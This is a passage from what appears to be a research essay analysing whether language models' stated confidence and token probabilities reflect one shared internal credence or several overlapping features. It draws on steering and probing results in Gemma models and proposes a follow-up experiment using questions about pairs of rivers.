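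Kumaran concludes that a model's stated confidence mostly expresses a readiness to commit to an answer. Stated confidence predicted whether the model later stood by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. The difference in concordance averaged 0.16 over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and response scale. The probability of the chosen option predicted both outcomes about equally well.

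A simpler explanation for part of this may be the shared prompt format. The prompts for stated confidence and for the later decision both showed the model its own answer and asked it to judge that answer. The two responses could agree partly for that reason, as responses to two questions about the same reading passage do. The probability of the chosen option was measured when the model answered, so it lacked this advantage.

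Neither account shows that stated confidence is only a matter of tone. Steering along the direction specific to stated confidence changed whether Gemma 4 gave its answer at all, which would not happen if that direction controlled only the choice between "certainly" and "probably". But the steering experiments don't distinguish a credence from boldness, because their multiple-choice questions could not show whether steering turns "no" into "yes". A few dozen yes-or-no questions about pairs of rivers, each asked in both orders, would distinguish the two.

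### One shared state or several

If a single credence caused both stated confidence and the probability of the chosen option, and one measure was noisier than the other, the noisier one should predict everything else less well. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied a test based on this reasoning to life satisfaction.

Kumaran's results for four models that answered without reasoning first do not fit this pattern. When all the confidence measures were used together to predict correctness, the probability of the chosen option alone accounted for 42% to 87% of what they could jointly explain, and the stated measures typically added about 2%. When they were used together to predict whether the model would stand by its answer, the better of the two stated measures typically added 34% and the probability of the chosen option 11%. Because the best predictor differed between the two outcomes, a single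 credence cannot be the only thing that connects the measures to both.

The steering results lead to the same conclusion. Adding what was left of either confidence direction in Gemma 4 after removing their shared part changed the model's decisions. If the two directions were imperfect estimates of one underlying direction, these remainders should have been mostly noise and had little effect.

Several overlapping features, as in Thomson's model, explain these findings better than a single shared state does, at least when the answers include stated percentages, token probabilities and decisions to abstain. The physics experiments also fit this explanation. The directions that predicted sensitivity to two kinds of irrelevant detail were nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.018), but switching off the same heads reduced both kinds of sensitivity.

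The number of separate features may vary between models. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and for the probability of the chosen option had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, close enough that Kumaran did not try to steer with what was left of each after removing their overlap. In reasoning models, the probability of the final token captures only a little of the model's uncertainty, so its contrast with stated confidence is harder to interpret.

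A single state is much more plausible for a narrow set of direct questions about simple facts. For such questions, differently worded instructions produced nearly the same truth direction, and a probe trained on one-step sums also worked on facts about cities. The Tagus prompts roughly fit this description, but Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts don't, because they range from stated probabilities to bets.

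The missing experiment looks feasible. Smolin and Wilder tested two of the smaller Gemma 3 models, whose internals are open to researchers, and Kumaran and colleagues have steered a larger one. Someone could find a truth direction using questions about a few hundred pairs of rivers, shift the model's activations along it by a fixed amount, and give the steered model all 16 kinds of prompt. Shifts of the same size in random directions and the reversed questions would serve as controls.
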